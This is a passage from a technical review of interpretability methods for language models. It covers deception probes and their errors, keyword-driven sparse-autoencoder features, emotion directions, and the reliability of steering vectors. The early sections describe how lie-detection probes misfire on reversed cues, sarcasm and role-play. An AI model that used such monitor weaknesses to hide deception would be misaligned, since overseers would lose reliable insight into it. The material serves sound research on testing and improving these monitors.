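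Correlations can also reverse unintentionally. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) tested deception probes on four kinds of lie told by language models. One logistic-regression probe had an AUROC of 0.84 when the model misrepresented facts about itself, such as whether it was human, and 0.13 when it denied knowing how to do something dangerous. A reversed cue could explain the second score. In that dataset, the lies are denials and the honest answers admit knowledge, so a probe that associated cautious answers with honesty would rank the lies as more honest.

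Moustafa and colleagues also trained a probe on half of each dataset and tested it on the other half. It scored 0.95 on the denials, which they treat as an upper bound on how well lies can be separated from honest answers. But if the lies and honest answers in this dataset are worded differently, a probe could reach 0.95 by distinguishing denials from admissions.

### Honest answers that look deceptive

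A test set can also contain only honest text that resembles deception, so that every flag is a false positive. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, built several such sets for two of Goldowsky-Dill's probes, one trained on instructions to be honest or dishonest and the other on role-play in which a character has a reason to lie. In one set, the model completes statements sarcastically. In another, it plays a game called "Wrong Answers Only". In a third, it plays an actor rehearsing a scene and recites a line from the prompt, such as "My grandmother had urgent surgery last week." Both probes flagged 87% to 100% of the answers in each of these three sets.

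The probes flagged less than 36% of answers in which the model paraphrased or translated a character's lie, so a deceptive sentence in the output wasn't enough to trigger them. The answer format may have kept this rate low. In the published examples, the model surrounds its paraphrase or translation with comments on the task, and Gupta and colleagues average the probe's scores over all the tokens in an answer, so neutral comments would dilute a high score. False alarms were also below 36% when the model spoke as an alien new to Earth, but the published example correctly names Russia as the largest country, and a probe wouldn't be expected to flag a true statement. When the model spoke as a medieval peasant, the role-play probe flagged 96% of the answers and the other probe only 4%, which suggests that the role-play probe had learned to respond to some kinds of character.

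Gupta and colleagues count all these alarms as errors because the model isn't trying to mislead anyone. Some of them would be correct under von Klinski and colleagues' definition. A model playing "Wrong Answers Only" contradicts its default belief when it says that the Eiffel Tower is a trellis for dancing vines, so a lie detector should flag the statement. Flagging the recited line is a clearer error under either definition, because the model has no belief about the character's grandmother for the line to contradict.

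## Testing whether features and emotion directions respond to more than keywords

The probes for harm, lies and testing all learned from labelled texts. Sparse autoencoders find directions without labels, and researchers decide afterwards what each direction means. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large stock:

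activation ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed direction, called a feature, and each f is how active that feature is on the current token. An autoencoder for one layer of Gemma 3, an open-weight model from Google, has 16,384 features, most of them inactive on any given token. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts on which it is most active.

Labelling features this way makes it easy to mistake a response to a keyword for a response to a concept. Suppose a feature responds only to the word "wait". Models often write "wait" before they check a step, so the texts that activate the feature most would be passages of careful checking, and a reader could label it "self-correction".

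### Why sparsity can favour a keyword

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, give a reason to expect such features. They treat the activation of a reasoning text as the sum of a cue that all reasoning texts share, such as "wait", and whatever varies from text to text, such as phrasing and the order of steps. The shared cue lies along a single direction, while the variation spreads over many. The autoencoder is trained with a penalty of λ per unit of activity to keep most features at zero. If the directions are at right angles, the best solution subtracts λ/2 from the size of every component and sets any component smaller than λ/2 to zero.

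For example, suppose the cue has size 1 and the varying part also has a length of about 1, spread over 100 directions, so that a typical component is 0.1. With λ = 0.4, the autoencoder shrinks the cue to 0.8 and sets nearly all the other components to zero, because they are below 0.2. It keeps 64% of the cue's squared length and about 1% of the varying part's.

The calculation assumes that reasoning texts have only the cue in common. If they also shared a direction for reasoning itself, the autoencoder would keep that direction for the same reason. The argument therefore shows how a keyword feature can arise, but it doesn't rule out a reasoning feature.

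### Inserting keywords into ordinary text

Earlier studies had identified "reasoning features" by comparing activity on reasoning texts and other texts. Ma and colleagues tested whether a few words are enough to activate them:

1. Take 1,000 reasoning texts and 1,000 ordinary web texts, in pieces of 64 tokens. One set of reasoning texts contained worked solutions to hard maths problems, and another contained reasoning about general questions.
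2. Record each feature's highest activity in each text. Keep the 100 features with the largest Cohen's d, which is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups.
3. For each of these features, find the tokens and the runs of two or three tokens on which it is most active.
4. Insert a few of them into the ordinary texts. Ma and colleagues put three tokens at the start, scattered them or swapped them for random words. They also inserted short runs, and tokens together with the words that usually precede them.
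5. Compute Cohen's d again, now between the ordinary texts with and without the insertions, and classify the feature by its largest rise.

A d of at least 0.8 counted as token-driven, 0.5 to 0.8 as partially token-driven, and 0.2 to 0.5 as weakly token-driven. Across 22 combinations of model, layer, and dataset, 45% to 90% of the candidates fell into one of these classes. The table shows four of the combinations.

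| Model and layer | Reasoning texts | Token-driven | Partially | Weakly | No clear rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, layer 22 | maths | 63 | 9 | 18 | 10 |
| Gemma-3-12B, layer 22 | maths | 23 | 6 | 16 | 55 |
| Gemma-3-12B, layer 22 | general | 33 | 8 | 15 | 44 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, layer 19 | general | 25 | 14 | 20 | 41 |

The upper figure of 90% includes small effects. Counting only large effects, the share is between 23% and 66% in the 14 combinations that used these three models. Classifying each feature by its largest rise across several kinds of insertion also raises these percentages.

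Cohen's d doesn't show how much of a feature's response the keywords explain. If a feature is almost always inactive on ordinary text, its standard deviation there is tiny, so even weak activity gives a large d. The test should also compare the feature's activity after the keywords are inserted with its usual activity on reasoning text. Inserting the same number of unrelated tokens would show how much of the increase in activity comes from disrupting the text.

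### Searching for counterexamples

For features that showed no clear rise, Ma and colleagues used the language model Gemini 3 Pro to look for counterexamples. They gave Gemini texts that activated a feature, and it proposed a pattern that the feature might detect. It then wrote texts that had the pattern but no reasoning, and paraphrased the reasoning texts to change their wording but keep their logic. A text without reasoning counted as a false positive if it activated the feature at more than half of its maximum on the original reasoning samples, and a paraphrase counted as a miss if it activated the feature at less than 5% of that maximum. The search ran for up to ten rounds and stopped early once it had found three false positives and three misses.

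None of the 248 features examined qualified as a genuine reasoning feature, and the procedure classified 236 as confounds with high confidence. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or "The problem asks".

These counterexamples show that a feature's label is sometimes wrong, but not how often. A feature that tracked reasoning in 99% of natural texts might still fail after ten rounds of searching for counterexamples. Running the same search on features whose meaning is uncontroversial, such as a feature for French text, would show whether any feature can pass.

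A more basic objection is that a keyword-sensitive feature may still take part in reasoning. If a model writes "wait" and then rechecks a step, a feature that responds to the word could have triggered the recheck. Ma and colleagues accept that features may mix cues with aspects of reasoning, and that reasoning may be spread across many features.

Their one intervention doesn't settle this. They strengthened three of the top features in Gemma-3-12B, one at a time, and accuracy on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. Two of these scores are below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the intervention may simply have damaged the model's answers. A more direct test of whether the model needs these features would be to switch them off while it reasons and compare the result with switching off random features of similar strength.

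### Emotions without emotion words

Emotion probes have the same ambiguity, since a probe that labels "I am furious" as anger may have detected the emotion or only the word "furious". *AIPsy-Affect* (Keeman, 2026) contains 480 short English texts designed to separate the two. Of these, 192 describe situations that should evoke one of eight emotions, without naming the emotion or using a close synonym. Each has a neutral counterpart with the same characters, objects and setting. In one pair, a man finds that his brother has emptied his daughter's college fund. In the neutral version, the fund has grown and the brother's deposits are routine. The other texts are 48 milder emotional situations and 48 vivid descriptions with nothing at stake, such as a lathe cutting brass.

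Keeman checked the texts with VADER, a tool that scores sentiment mainly by adding up fixed values for individual words. VADER still separated the emotional texts from their neutral counterparts (p = 2 × 10⁻¹⁰), with an AUROC of 0.69 when calculated from the reported test statistic. None of the 441 strongly positive or negative words it found names an emotion. The difference came from words describing the situation, such as "died" and "withdrawal". VADER's scores also didn't match the intended emotions, since the typical text about amazement scored as negative and the typical text about rage as slightly positive.

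A neural classifier trained on Reddit comments did little better at telling emotional texts from neutral ones, with an AUROC of 0.73. It classified the emotion correctly in only 5.2% of texts without emotion words, compared with 82.5% of texts with them.

A probe that separates the matched texts can't be relying on the names of emotions, but it could still be relying on other words. On an earlier set of 96 pairs, Keeman's probes reached an AUROC of 1.000 in fairly early layers of all six models tested. VADER's AUROC was far lower, at 0.69, but its word scores were fixed in advance, while the probes were trained on the texts. A word-count classifier trained on the same pairs would be a fair text-only baseline.

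A probe could also use sentence rhythm to tell the emotional texts from the neutral ones. The two versions of the college-fund story have 82 and 81 words, but the emotional one has eight sentences, including the fragment "Zero balance", and the neutral one has six. If the other pairs differ in the same way, short sentences would predict emotion. The vivid descriptions help rule out a probe that merely detects rich detail. Keeman goes further and argues that a probe that responds to the emotional texts but not to these descriptions is detecting emotion. However, the descriptions also lack conflict between people, so the probe might be detecting conflict instead.

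A baseline trained on word counts could score well even without emotion names. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026) computed directions for 171 emotions in six Gemma 2 models, using 1,200 generated stories for each emotion. One test fitted a map between two models on some of the emotions, then checked whether it placed each remaining emotion nearest its own direction in the other model. When the two models' directions came from stories on different topics, the map did so for 87% to 92% of emotions. Word counts alone, with no language model or fitted map, matched emotions across the two sets of topics 88% of the time, and removing the emotions' single-word names didn't change the result.

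Hollowell also measured what the models add to the individual words. This involved computing the emotion directions first from the embedding table, which gives each token a fixed vector regardless of context, and then from a layer two-thirds of the way through each model. The main axis of variation among the directions should reflect valence, or how positive or negative an emotion is. Its correlation with human valence ratings was 0.48 to 0.51 in the embedding table and 0.71 to 0.78 at the later layer. For arousal, or how intense an emotion is, the correlation with a second axis rose from between 0.12 and 0.18 to between 0.36 and 0.67. The individual words therefore carry a good part of the valence signal, and context adds to it.

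### Replacing content words with invented ones

Another control removes the content words. In *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG*, Radwan, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a valence direction from nine very short stories, one for each of eight emotions and one neutral. The story for joy is about an unexpected acceptance letter, and the one for sadness is about photographs of a friend who has died. A language model wrote 50 paraphrases of each story. Radwan and colleagues averaged Qwen3-4B's activations over each set of paraphrases and took the direction along which the nine averages varied most. This direction separated positive from negative sentences in SST-2, a dataset of film reviews, with an AUROC of 0.832.

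They then replaced every content word in the nine stories with a pronounceable made-up word and kept the grammar and function words. The AUROC fell from above 0.83 to about 0.52, close to the 0.51 for random directions. Grammar and the story template are therefore not enough to produce the direction.

Radwan and colleagues conclude that the signal lies in semantic content. But invented words remove the sentiment vocabulary and the meaning of the story together, so the loss of the signal doesn't show which of them mattered. Two other versions of the stories would separate them:

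| Version of the stories | Sentiment vocabulary | Meaning of the whole story |
|---|---|---|
| Original | present | present |
| Invented content words | removed | removed |
| Original words in random order | present | mostly removed |
| Same events, without positive or negative words | removed | present |

If a direction from the shuffled stories also scored about 0.83, vocabulary would be enough to explain the result. The paraphrases also need to be checked for emotion words such as "angry". None of the nine original stories names its emotion, but the paraphrasing model could have added such words because it was told to preserve "all emotional content" in different words.

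The test data can also make it hard to tell whether a direction responds to more than keywords. Film reviews are full of words like "dull" and "wonderful", so a direction that tracked only such words would do well on them. Reviews whose words and verdict disagree, such as "not the wonderful film I was promised", would be more informative.

The direction also holds little sentiment information that Qwen3-4B doesn't encode elsewhere. A probe trained on the full activations had an AUROC of 0.909 on SST-2. When Radwan and colleagues removed the direction and retrained the probe, it still reached 0.907.

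### Good news and bad news at different depths

Keywords may also explain a claim about where models process valence. For *Negative Before Positive*, Venkatesh (2026) wrote 100 sets of three prompts, each with good news, bad news and a neutral version. In one set, the user was accepted into a PhD programme, was rejected from it, or received an email about it. Venkatesh saved a model's activations on the good or bad news, copied them into its run on the neutral prompt one layer at a time, and measured how much this shifted the model's next-word prediction towards words like "congratulations". In three small Llama and Qwen models, the effect of good news peaked at 53–66% of the model's depth and that of bad news at 14–27%.

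Venkatesh tested whether the models were responding only to the topic. In 69% to 85% of the sets, good news raised the score and bad news lowered it, although the topic was the same. Topic is therefore an unlikely explanation, but a model that only detected the words "accepted" and "rejected" would give the same result. Venkatesh acknowledges that words such as "rejected" and "denied" may be distinctive enough for early layers to detect, and did not control for word frequency. The difference in depth also appeared within prompts about study, work and personal life, although for work it fell short of significance in the largest model (p = 0.069). Splitting the prompts by subject doesn't rule out keyword detection, because each subject has distinctive words for bad news.

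A low score may also reflect a lack of congratulation more than a negative reaction. The score is the log probability of the positive words minus that of "okay", "noted", "fine", "ordinary", "received" and "sorry", and only "sorry" is clearly a response to bad news. Venkatesh tried two other word lists and got similar scores for the prompts, but did not report whether the peak layers stayed the same.

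A crossed design could test the keyword explanation. For example, "The court rejected the claim against me" reports good news using "rejected", a word typical of bad news. If the effect of such prompts peaked in early layers, the depth of the peak would depend on the word. If it peaked in late layers, the depth would depend on the outcome.

Hollowell's October 2026 study examines depth with a different method. At each layer, Hollowell projected every emotion's direction onto the model's vocabulary and recorded the rank of the emotion's own word among 256,000 tokens. A word counted as readable once it ranked in the top 10,000. Positive emotion words became readable no later than negative ones in all six models, which is not what we would expect if models processed negative valence first.

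Word frequency matters here too, because common words such as "happy" might rank highly for reasons unrelated to emotion. Hollowell's result held after controlling for frequency in the four smaller models, but the order in the two 27-billion-parameter models was not tested this way. The control would be most useful in these larger models, where the typical emotion word becomes readable only halfway through, so there is a real order to explain. In the smaller models, the typical word is readable from the first layer, which leaves little room for one kind to come before the other.

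Hollowell's result doesn't refute Venkatesh's, because the two studies used different models and a direction can affect a model's output before its word is readable. But the claim that negative valence comes first did not hold up when the same kind of experiment controlled for word frequency, and a second method didn't find the same order.

### Tracing a probe's score back to features

Researchers can also look inside the model for the features that produce a probe's score, instead of changing the texts. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) does this with transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but rebuild the output of a model's computations instead of its activations. Because the rebuilt output is a sum of features, the method can trace how much each feature contributed to the probe's score on a given prompt. The paper's main results are for probes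 on Gemma-2-2B.

For a sentiment probe trained on SST-2, the most informative feature appeared in 87 of 100 cases and was almost equally active on positive and negative reviews. Palit and colleagues suggest that it detects the kind of text, not its sentiment. Such a feature can raise the probe's score on all film reviews, but can't help it tell positive reviews from negative ones. The probe's accuracy must therefore come from other features, and its scores may not be comparable between reviews and other texts. One of the other features responded to positive superlatives, including those in proper names. Another responded to expressions of surprise, regret and suspicion, and was active more often on negative reviews.

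The toxicity probe depended more clearly on keywords. Two features in the first layer carried most of the signal, one for insults about people's intelligence and the other for slurs and strong expletives. Palit and colleagues had chosen paired data to separate toxicity from keywords, but this evidently didn't stop the probe from relying on them. A slur often makes a message toxic, but a probe that relies on such words can wrongly flag a harassment report that quotes one, just as trigger words caused false alarms in probes for harmful prompts. It can also miss a cruel message that is politely worded.

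One feature appeared in 71 prompts that required multi-step reasoning and in none that required simple recall. It responded to comparisons such as "formal or casual". The two kinds of question came from different datasets, so the feature may reflect how one dataset phrases its questions. A feature that Palit and colleagues call a falsehood detector responded strongly to the names of cities and countries, which also appear in true statements about geography.

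Palit and colleagues also tested whether the features that contribute to a probe's score affect what the model writes. Removing the features that contributed only to the toxicity score cut it from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next word. Removing those that contributed only to the next word changed that word every time and barely affected the score. These results are weaker evidence than they seem that the two sets of features work separately, because the task didn't require the model to use toxicity to choose the next word.

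In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Bin Ather and colleagues (2026) asked two small Qwen2.5 models whether a text was positive or negative, a task where emotion should matter. They computed eight emotion directions from GoEmotions, a set of labelled Reddit comments. A probe given only a tweet's position along these directions classified its sentiment with 89% accuracy in the smaller model and 91% in the larger one.

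To test whether the models themselves used the directions, Khan and colleagues removed them from the activations. As a control, they removed random sets of directions, and they adjusted the emotion removal so that both changed the activations by about the same amount. On tweets, removing the emotion directions lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points more than the random removal in the smaller model and by 1.1 points more in the larger one. On SST-2, the extra drops were 0.7 and 0.6 points, neither significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

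The effect on tweets survives the comparison with random directions, but it is small, and Khan and colleagues say it doesn't establish a uniquely emotional mechanism. It may even come from emotion vocabulary alone. Keeman lists GoEmotions among the datasets whose texts contain words for the emotions they illustrate, so the directions may partly represent those words. Recomputing the directions from texts without such keywords and repeating the removal would show how much of the effect remains.

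## Building and checking steering vectors

Khan and colleagues removed emotion directions from a model to see whether it needed them. Steering does the reverse, adding a direction to see whether the model's output changes. With many positive prompts, which show the wanted behaviour, and many negative ones, which show its opposite, the steering vector is

v = mean(h, positive) − mean(h, negative)

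where h is the activation at one layer, usually at the last token. While the model writes, h + αv replaces h at that layer, and α sets the strength.

The subtraction keeps every property whose average differs between the two sets of prompts. To see this, treat an activation as approximately a sum:

h = μ + c·C + f₁·F₁ + f₂·F₂ + … + noise

Here μ is what all the prompts share, c is how strongly a prompt expresses the concept, and C is the concept's direction. Each f is a surface property with its own direction F, such as the prompt's length, its syntax, whether it ends in "A", or whether it contains "not". Subtracting the averages gives

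v = Δc·C + Δf₁·F₁ + Δf₂·F₂ + …

where each Δ is the positive average minus the negative average. Adding more prompts of the same kind reduces the noise but not the Δf terms.

### One concept and one answer letter

Suppose an activation has only two numbers. The first is +1 if the text shows the behaviour and −1 if it doesn't. The second is +2 if the text ends in "A" and −2 if it ends in "B". We make two texts from each of 100 multiple-choice questions. The positive text ends in the letter of the option showing the behaviour, and the negative text ends in the other letter.

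If the behaviour is option A in 90 of the questions, the positive texts average (1, 1.6) and the negative ones average (−1, −1.6), so v = (2, 3.2), and the letter component is larger than the behaviour component. If the behaviour is option A in 50 of the questions, the letter components cancel and v = (2, 0).

Suppose each unit along the first axis adds 1 to the score of the option showing the behaviour, and each unit along the second adds 1 to the score of "A" relative to "B". The table shows how far each vector moves the model towards the behaviour.

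| Training questions with the behaviour as A | v | Effect when the behaviour is A | Effect when it is B | Average on a balanced test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 of 100 | (2, 3.2) | +5.2 | −1.2 | +2.0 |
| 50 of 100 | (2, 0) | +2.0 | +2.0 | +2.0 |

The unbalanced vector pushes the model the wrong way whenever the behaviour is option B, but its average on a balanced test is the same as the other vector's. On test questions with the original 90 to 10 split, it would average +4.56 and look more than twice as good as the other vector. Researchers therefore need to report results separately for each letter.

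### Answer preferences in balanced data

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) gave the first systematic evidence on how reliably steering vectors work. They built vectors for 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions about behaviours and opinions, using Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. For each question, they applied the vector at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a line to the model's preference for the option showing the behaviour. They called the slope of this line steerability. In several datasets, almost half of the questions had a negative slope, which means that the vector shifted the model's preference in the wrong direction.

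Tan and colleagues randomised whether "A" or "B" labelled the answer showing the behaviour and, where the options were "Yes" and "No", which of those showed it. Steerability still depended on the answer token. Models were generally easier to steer towards "Yes" than towards "No". The easier letter varied by dataset. It was "B" in one about accepting a neutral new goal and "A" in one about self-awareness. These differences explained much of the variation in steerability between questions in some datasets, but in others most of it remained unexplained.

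Balanced data leave no average letter difference in the vector, according to the formula, so a vector that points towards "A" can't be the whole explanation. The model's response to the vector may instead depend on which letter or word stands for the behaviour. Balancing the training pairs doesn't correct this response, and Tan and colleagues say that balancing doesn't solve the problem. Their two models did well on mostly the same datasets and badly on mostly the same others, with a rank correlation of 0.77, which suggests that the data matter more than the model.

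### Different prompts, different vectors

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested how much the steering vector depends on the way prompts present a behaviour. They ran Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 of these datasets with seven prompt types. The types differed in whether the answer was already filled in, whether an instruction encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, and whether five worked examples came first.

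Vectors from all seven prompt types moved answers in the intended direction on average, and no type was clearly best. But about a third of answers to the test questions moved the wrong way, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. Vectors for the same behaviour also pointed in different directions when they came from different prompt types, with cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86. Random variation in the training sample can't explain this, because vectors from the same prompt type had similarities above 0.99 with 200 or more samples. If two nearly perpendicular vectors steer a behaviour about equally well, neither can be the only direction for that behaviour.

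Two geometric measures predicted which datasets would steer well. One is agreement, the cosine similarity between each pair's activation difference and the average vector. The other is separation, the distance between the positive and negative texts along the vector relative to their spread. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a longer study of the same data, concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction approximates the behaviour poorly.

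Neither measure shows that a vector represents the concept, because a consistent surface cue also makes the pairs' differences agree. In the invented example, a pair's difference is (2, 4) if the behaviour is option A and (2, −4) if it is option B. The average agreement is 0.84 for the unbalanced vector and 0.45 for the balanced one, so the confounded vector looks more coherent. These measures help predict success once the pairs are balanced.

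### Five checks

The checks below are in the order in which it makes sense to run them.

| Check | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced, matched pairs | The matched properties don't enter the vector on average | Properties that nobody matched |
| Random vectors of equal length | The effect depends on the direction, not only on the size of the change | Whether the direction is concept or wording |
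| Vectors built from the surface difference alone | The known cue can't produce the whole effect | Other cues |
| New phrasings and formats | The vector isn't tied to one template | Cues that all the phrasings share |
| Prompts that negate the concept | The vector changes meaning, not just the odds of certain words | Other properties that change with the meaning |

### Matching the pairs automatically

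Some concepts have no obvious opposite to put in the negative prompts. For single words, *AutoLexSteer* (Wang, Cowley and colleagues, 2026) automatically generates prompt pairs as guessing games. To steer from "treasury" to "bank", the positive prompt asks the model to guess a word from clues such as "money, finance, teller, account", and the negative prompt uses "money, finance, bonds, reserve". The shared clues keep the subject the same, and neither list includes the answer.

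GPT-4o writes 500 pairs of lists for each pair of words, and four filters remove about three-quarters of them. The first rejects lists that contain the answer, a near-synonym or a vague word like "thing", and pairs whose two lists differ in length by more than two tokens. In the second, GPT-4o rechecks the clues. The third keeps a pair only if a probe can distinguish its two lists using the model's activations, and the fourth merges near-duplicates. The third filter doesn't protect against confounds, because a probe can also distinguish lists by their wording.

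The method also works for behaviours. Wang and colleagues compared it with vectors built from multiple-choice questions, using a language model to score Llama-3.1-8B's answers from 0 to 2. On harmful requests, the clue-list vector raised the refusal score from 0.46 to 1.66, and the multiple-choice vector raised it to 1.36. On harmless requests, where refusing is a mistake, the clue-list vector raised the score from 0.08 to 0.28, and the multiple-choice vector raised it to 0.58. The clue-list vector was thus both stronger and more selective. Matching may not have caused the improvement, because the clue-list vector also averages three separate contrasts. For behaviours, the researchers also had to switch off the check for near-synonyms, because it rejected clues such as "truthful" for "honest".

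### Control vectors

Adding a large enough vector in any direction can change what a model writes, so a steering vector should be compared with others of the same length. In *From Geometry to Behavior*, Xu (2026) built a vector for explaining by analogy from pairs of prompts such as "Explain [concept] using an analogy" and "Explain [concept] technically". Adding it to Gemma-2-9B-IT raised the average quality score from 3.22 to 3.94 out of 5, while random vectors of the same length left it at about 3.22. Subtracting the vector while the model answered prompts that invited analogies lowered the analogy quality score from 3.22 to 2.41.

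Random vectors are a weak control, because almost any direction computed from real prompts will affect a model more than a random one. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, show the difference with function vectors. A function vector represents a task, such as translating English words into Spanish, and is computed by averaging the outputs of selected parts of the model over many prompts that demonstrate the task with examples. The study measured each vector's effect as a fraction of the gain from replacing the model's activations, at the chosen layer and every later one, with those from a prompt with correct examples.

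In Llama, the task's own vector had an effect of 0.82, and none of the equal-length comparison vectors exceeded 0.09. In Qwen, the task's own vector had an effect of 0.54, compared with 0.18 for a random vector and at least 0.61 for a different task's vector. Comparing it only with the random vector would have wrongly suggested that the effect was specific to the task. A vector for an unrelated concept, built the same way and scaled to the same length, is therefore a much better control than a random one.

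The most direct control for wording is a vector that contains only the surface difference. In the invented example, this vector is the average activation for texts ending in "A" minus the average for texts ending in "B", with the behaviour equally common in both groups. The result is (0, 4). When it is scaled to the length of the letter part of the unbalanced vector, it moves answers by +3.2 if the behaviour is option A and by −3.2 if it is option B. These shifts are the part of the unbalanced vector's effect that comes from the letter.

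Wang and colleagues used a similar control for words. They subtracted the model's fixed input embedding of "treasury" from that of "bank", scaled the result to the length of their clue-list vector and added it at the same layer. On sentences that called for the target word, this control scored 0.43 out of 2, compared with 1.28 for the clue-list vector, and it made the text much less fluent. This suggests that the clue-list vector contains more than word identity. However, the control came from input embeddings and was added at layer 11, where the same words may have different directions. A vector computed at layer 11 from prompts that merely mention the two words would be a fairer comparison.

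Researchers can also remove a known cue from the vector, as Li and Kim did for grammaticality. About 10% of the length of Xu's analogy vector lay along the direction that makes the model write "Imagine". At a strength of 2, Gemma repeated the word 37 to 40 times. After Xu projected out this direction and those of similar words, the count fell to between 3 and 6, so a cue that makes up a small part of a vector's length can apparently dominate the output at high strengths. At strengths of 0.5 to 1, the original and cleaned vectors worked about equally well, so the effect on analogies remained without these cues. At strengths of 3 and above, the cleaned vector sometimes made the model repeat other words, such as "picture", which suggests that it still contained other lexical cues.

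### New phrasings and formats

*Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) computed function vectors for seven relations between words, such as antonyms and plurals. It presented each relation as English examples, French or Spanish examples, and multiple-choice questions. For the same relation, the vector from open-ended prompts was nearly perpendicular to the vector from multiple-choice prompts.

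The format of the prompts used to build a vector also appeared in the output. In one test, Llama-3.1-70B had to complete "salty →" after a mixture of antonyms and French translations. Three antonym vectors changed the model's answer, but only the one built from English prompts produced the English antonym, raising the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The vector from French prompts mainly raised the probability of the first syllables of French words, and the one from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points.

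Opiełka and colleagues then built vectors from the parts of the model whose activations were most similar for the same relation across formats. These raised "sweet" by 49 points when built from English prompts, 54 from French prompts and 35 from multiple-choice prompts. They were usually weaker than function vectors on prompts in the format they were built from, but transferred better to other formats. Selecting for consistency across formats can therefore reduce the influence of form, though it makes the vectors somewhat weaker.

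### Negation and word frequency

Few studies directly test how negation affects steering, although many prompt pairs contain it. Tan and colleagues list a positive and a negative instruction for each of 39 behaviours, such as "You are politically liberal" and "You are not politically liberal". In 35 of these pairs, only the negative instruction contains "not". A vector built from such pairs would encode the difference between negated and plain sentences as well as the behaviour.

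Tan and colleagues mostly used these instructions to test whether a vector still worked when the prompt encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. It generally did, though less well than on the original prompts. This is a useful test of robustness, but it doesn't measure how much "not" contributes to a vector. Four instructions would be enough to do that:

| Instruction | Meaning | Contains "not" | Verb |
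|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the request. | accept | no | accept |
| Do not refuse the request. | accept | yes | refuse |
| Refuse the request. | refuse | no | refuse |
| Do not accept the request. | refuse | yes | accept |

The average of the first two rows minus the average of the last two gives a vector for meaning, in which both "not" and the verb cancel. Subtracting the rows without "not" from the rows with it gives a vector for negation alone, and subtracting the "refuse" rows from the "accept" rows gives one for the verb. Steering with each of the three vectors, scaled to the same length, would show which one changes the model's behaviour. The choice of layer matters because an early layer may not yet have combined "not" with the verb, as the inverted truth probes showed.

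The test prompt can also contain a negation. Suppose we add a vector for positive sentiment while the model completes "The film was not". If the vector only promotes positive words, the model may write "wonderful", which makes the review negative. If it promotes a positive meaning, the model should prefer "bad" or "boring".

Controls for word frequency are just as scarce. None of the filters in AutoLexSteer compares how common the clue words are. Its target words are all among the 10,000 most frequent words in a large web corpus, while the words it steers away from include rare ones such as "perfidy" and "equivocation". A vector averaged over several such words could partly point from rare words towards common ones. The weak effect of steering on unrelated sentences is some evidence against a general push towards common words, but matching the words for frequency would be a better test.

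### An apparent scaling trend

Measurement choices can create a pattern even if the vectors are sound. Wu, Zhao and Chen audited 17 models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (August 2026). They built directions for concepts such as Paris by subtracting the average activation on neutral sentences from the average on sentences about the concept. With a common set of default choices, steering grew steadily stronger from the smallest Qwen3 model to the one with 14 billion parameters, which made larger models seem easier to steer.

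The defaults were to use the vector at its original length, to fix the layer and strength in advance, and to score the probability of the target word's first token. But the same coefficient changed activations by anything from 12% to 27% of their length, depending on the model. Wu and colleagues therefore set the strength as a fraction c of the activation's length:

h′ = h + c·|h|·v/|v|

They also scored the target against a control, such as Paris against Tokyo, and chose the layer and strength using some concepts before testing on others. With these changes, the steering effect was positive in all five Qwen3 models up to 14 billion parameters. It rose by an estimated 0.31 per doubling of model size, with a 95% interval from −0.11 to 0.73. The audit therefore supports concept steering but doesn't establish that the effect grows with model size, though a moderate increase is still possible.

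Wu and colleagues say that correcting any one of the three choices removes the trend. Their breakdown shows this only for the score, because all four combinations of units and layer selection used the Paris-against-Tokyo kind of score. The choice of layer and strength can also create the opposite pattern. At one fixed setting, the share of concepts that passed their tests was 0.50 and 0.88 in the two smallest models but 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25 in the next three, which could be mistaken for a decline with size.

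To pass, a concept's direction had to raise the concept's score, the control concept's direction had to lower it, and random directions had to do neither. These are good tests of whether a direction has a specific effect, but they can't distinguish an effect on the concept from an effect on its name, because a vector that only made the word "Paris" more likely could pass all of them.

### Does successful steering show that the concept was found?

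A vector that changes behaviour must contain something the model uses, whereas a probe can rely on a mere correlate of the concept. Steering is therefore often considered stronger evidence than probing, but what the model uses can be a surface cue. For example, the multiple-choice vector of Opiełka and colleagues strongly affected the next token by promoting a bracket. An experiment that adds the whole vector can't show which of its components caused the change.

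Probability can also confound steering vectors, as it did truth probes. In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) built vectors by subtracting the activations for wrong answers from those for correct answers. They added these vectors to Gemma-3-4B on questions about social bias and safety. The same vector steered the model towards whichever answer it already gave more probability, even when that answer was wrong.

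Yu and colleagues conclude that such vectors track the model's distribution over answers rather than correctness. They support this with a related experiment in which they trained probes only on pairs of wrong answers, to predict which answer the model assigned a higher probability. On a set of science questions, using the Qwen2.5-7B probe to choose answers gave the correct one 78% of the time, compared with 50% when choosing the answer with the highest average log probability per token.

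The steering result could also mean that the vector represents "correct according to the model". A model usually gives the most probability to the answer it represents as correct, so such a vector would also favour wrong answers on questions the model gets wrong. Separating the two explanations requires questions where the model represents the correct answer as correct but gives it a low probability, like those in von Klinski and colleagues' game that rewarded wrong answers.

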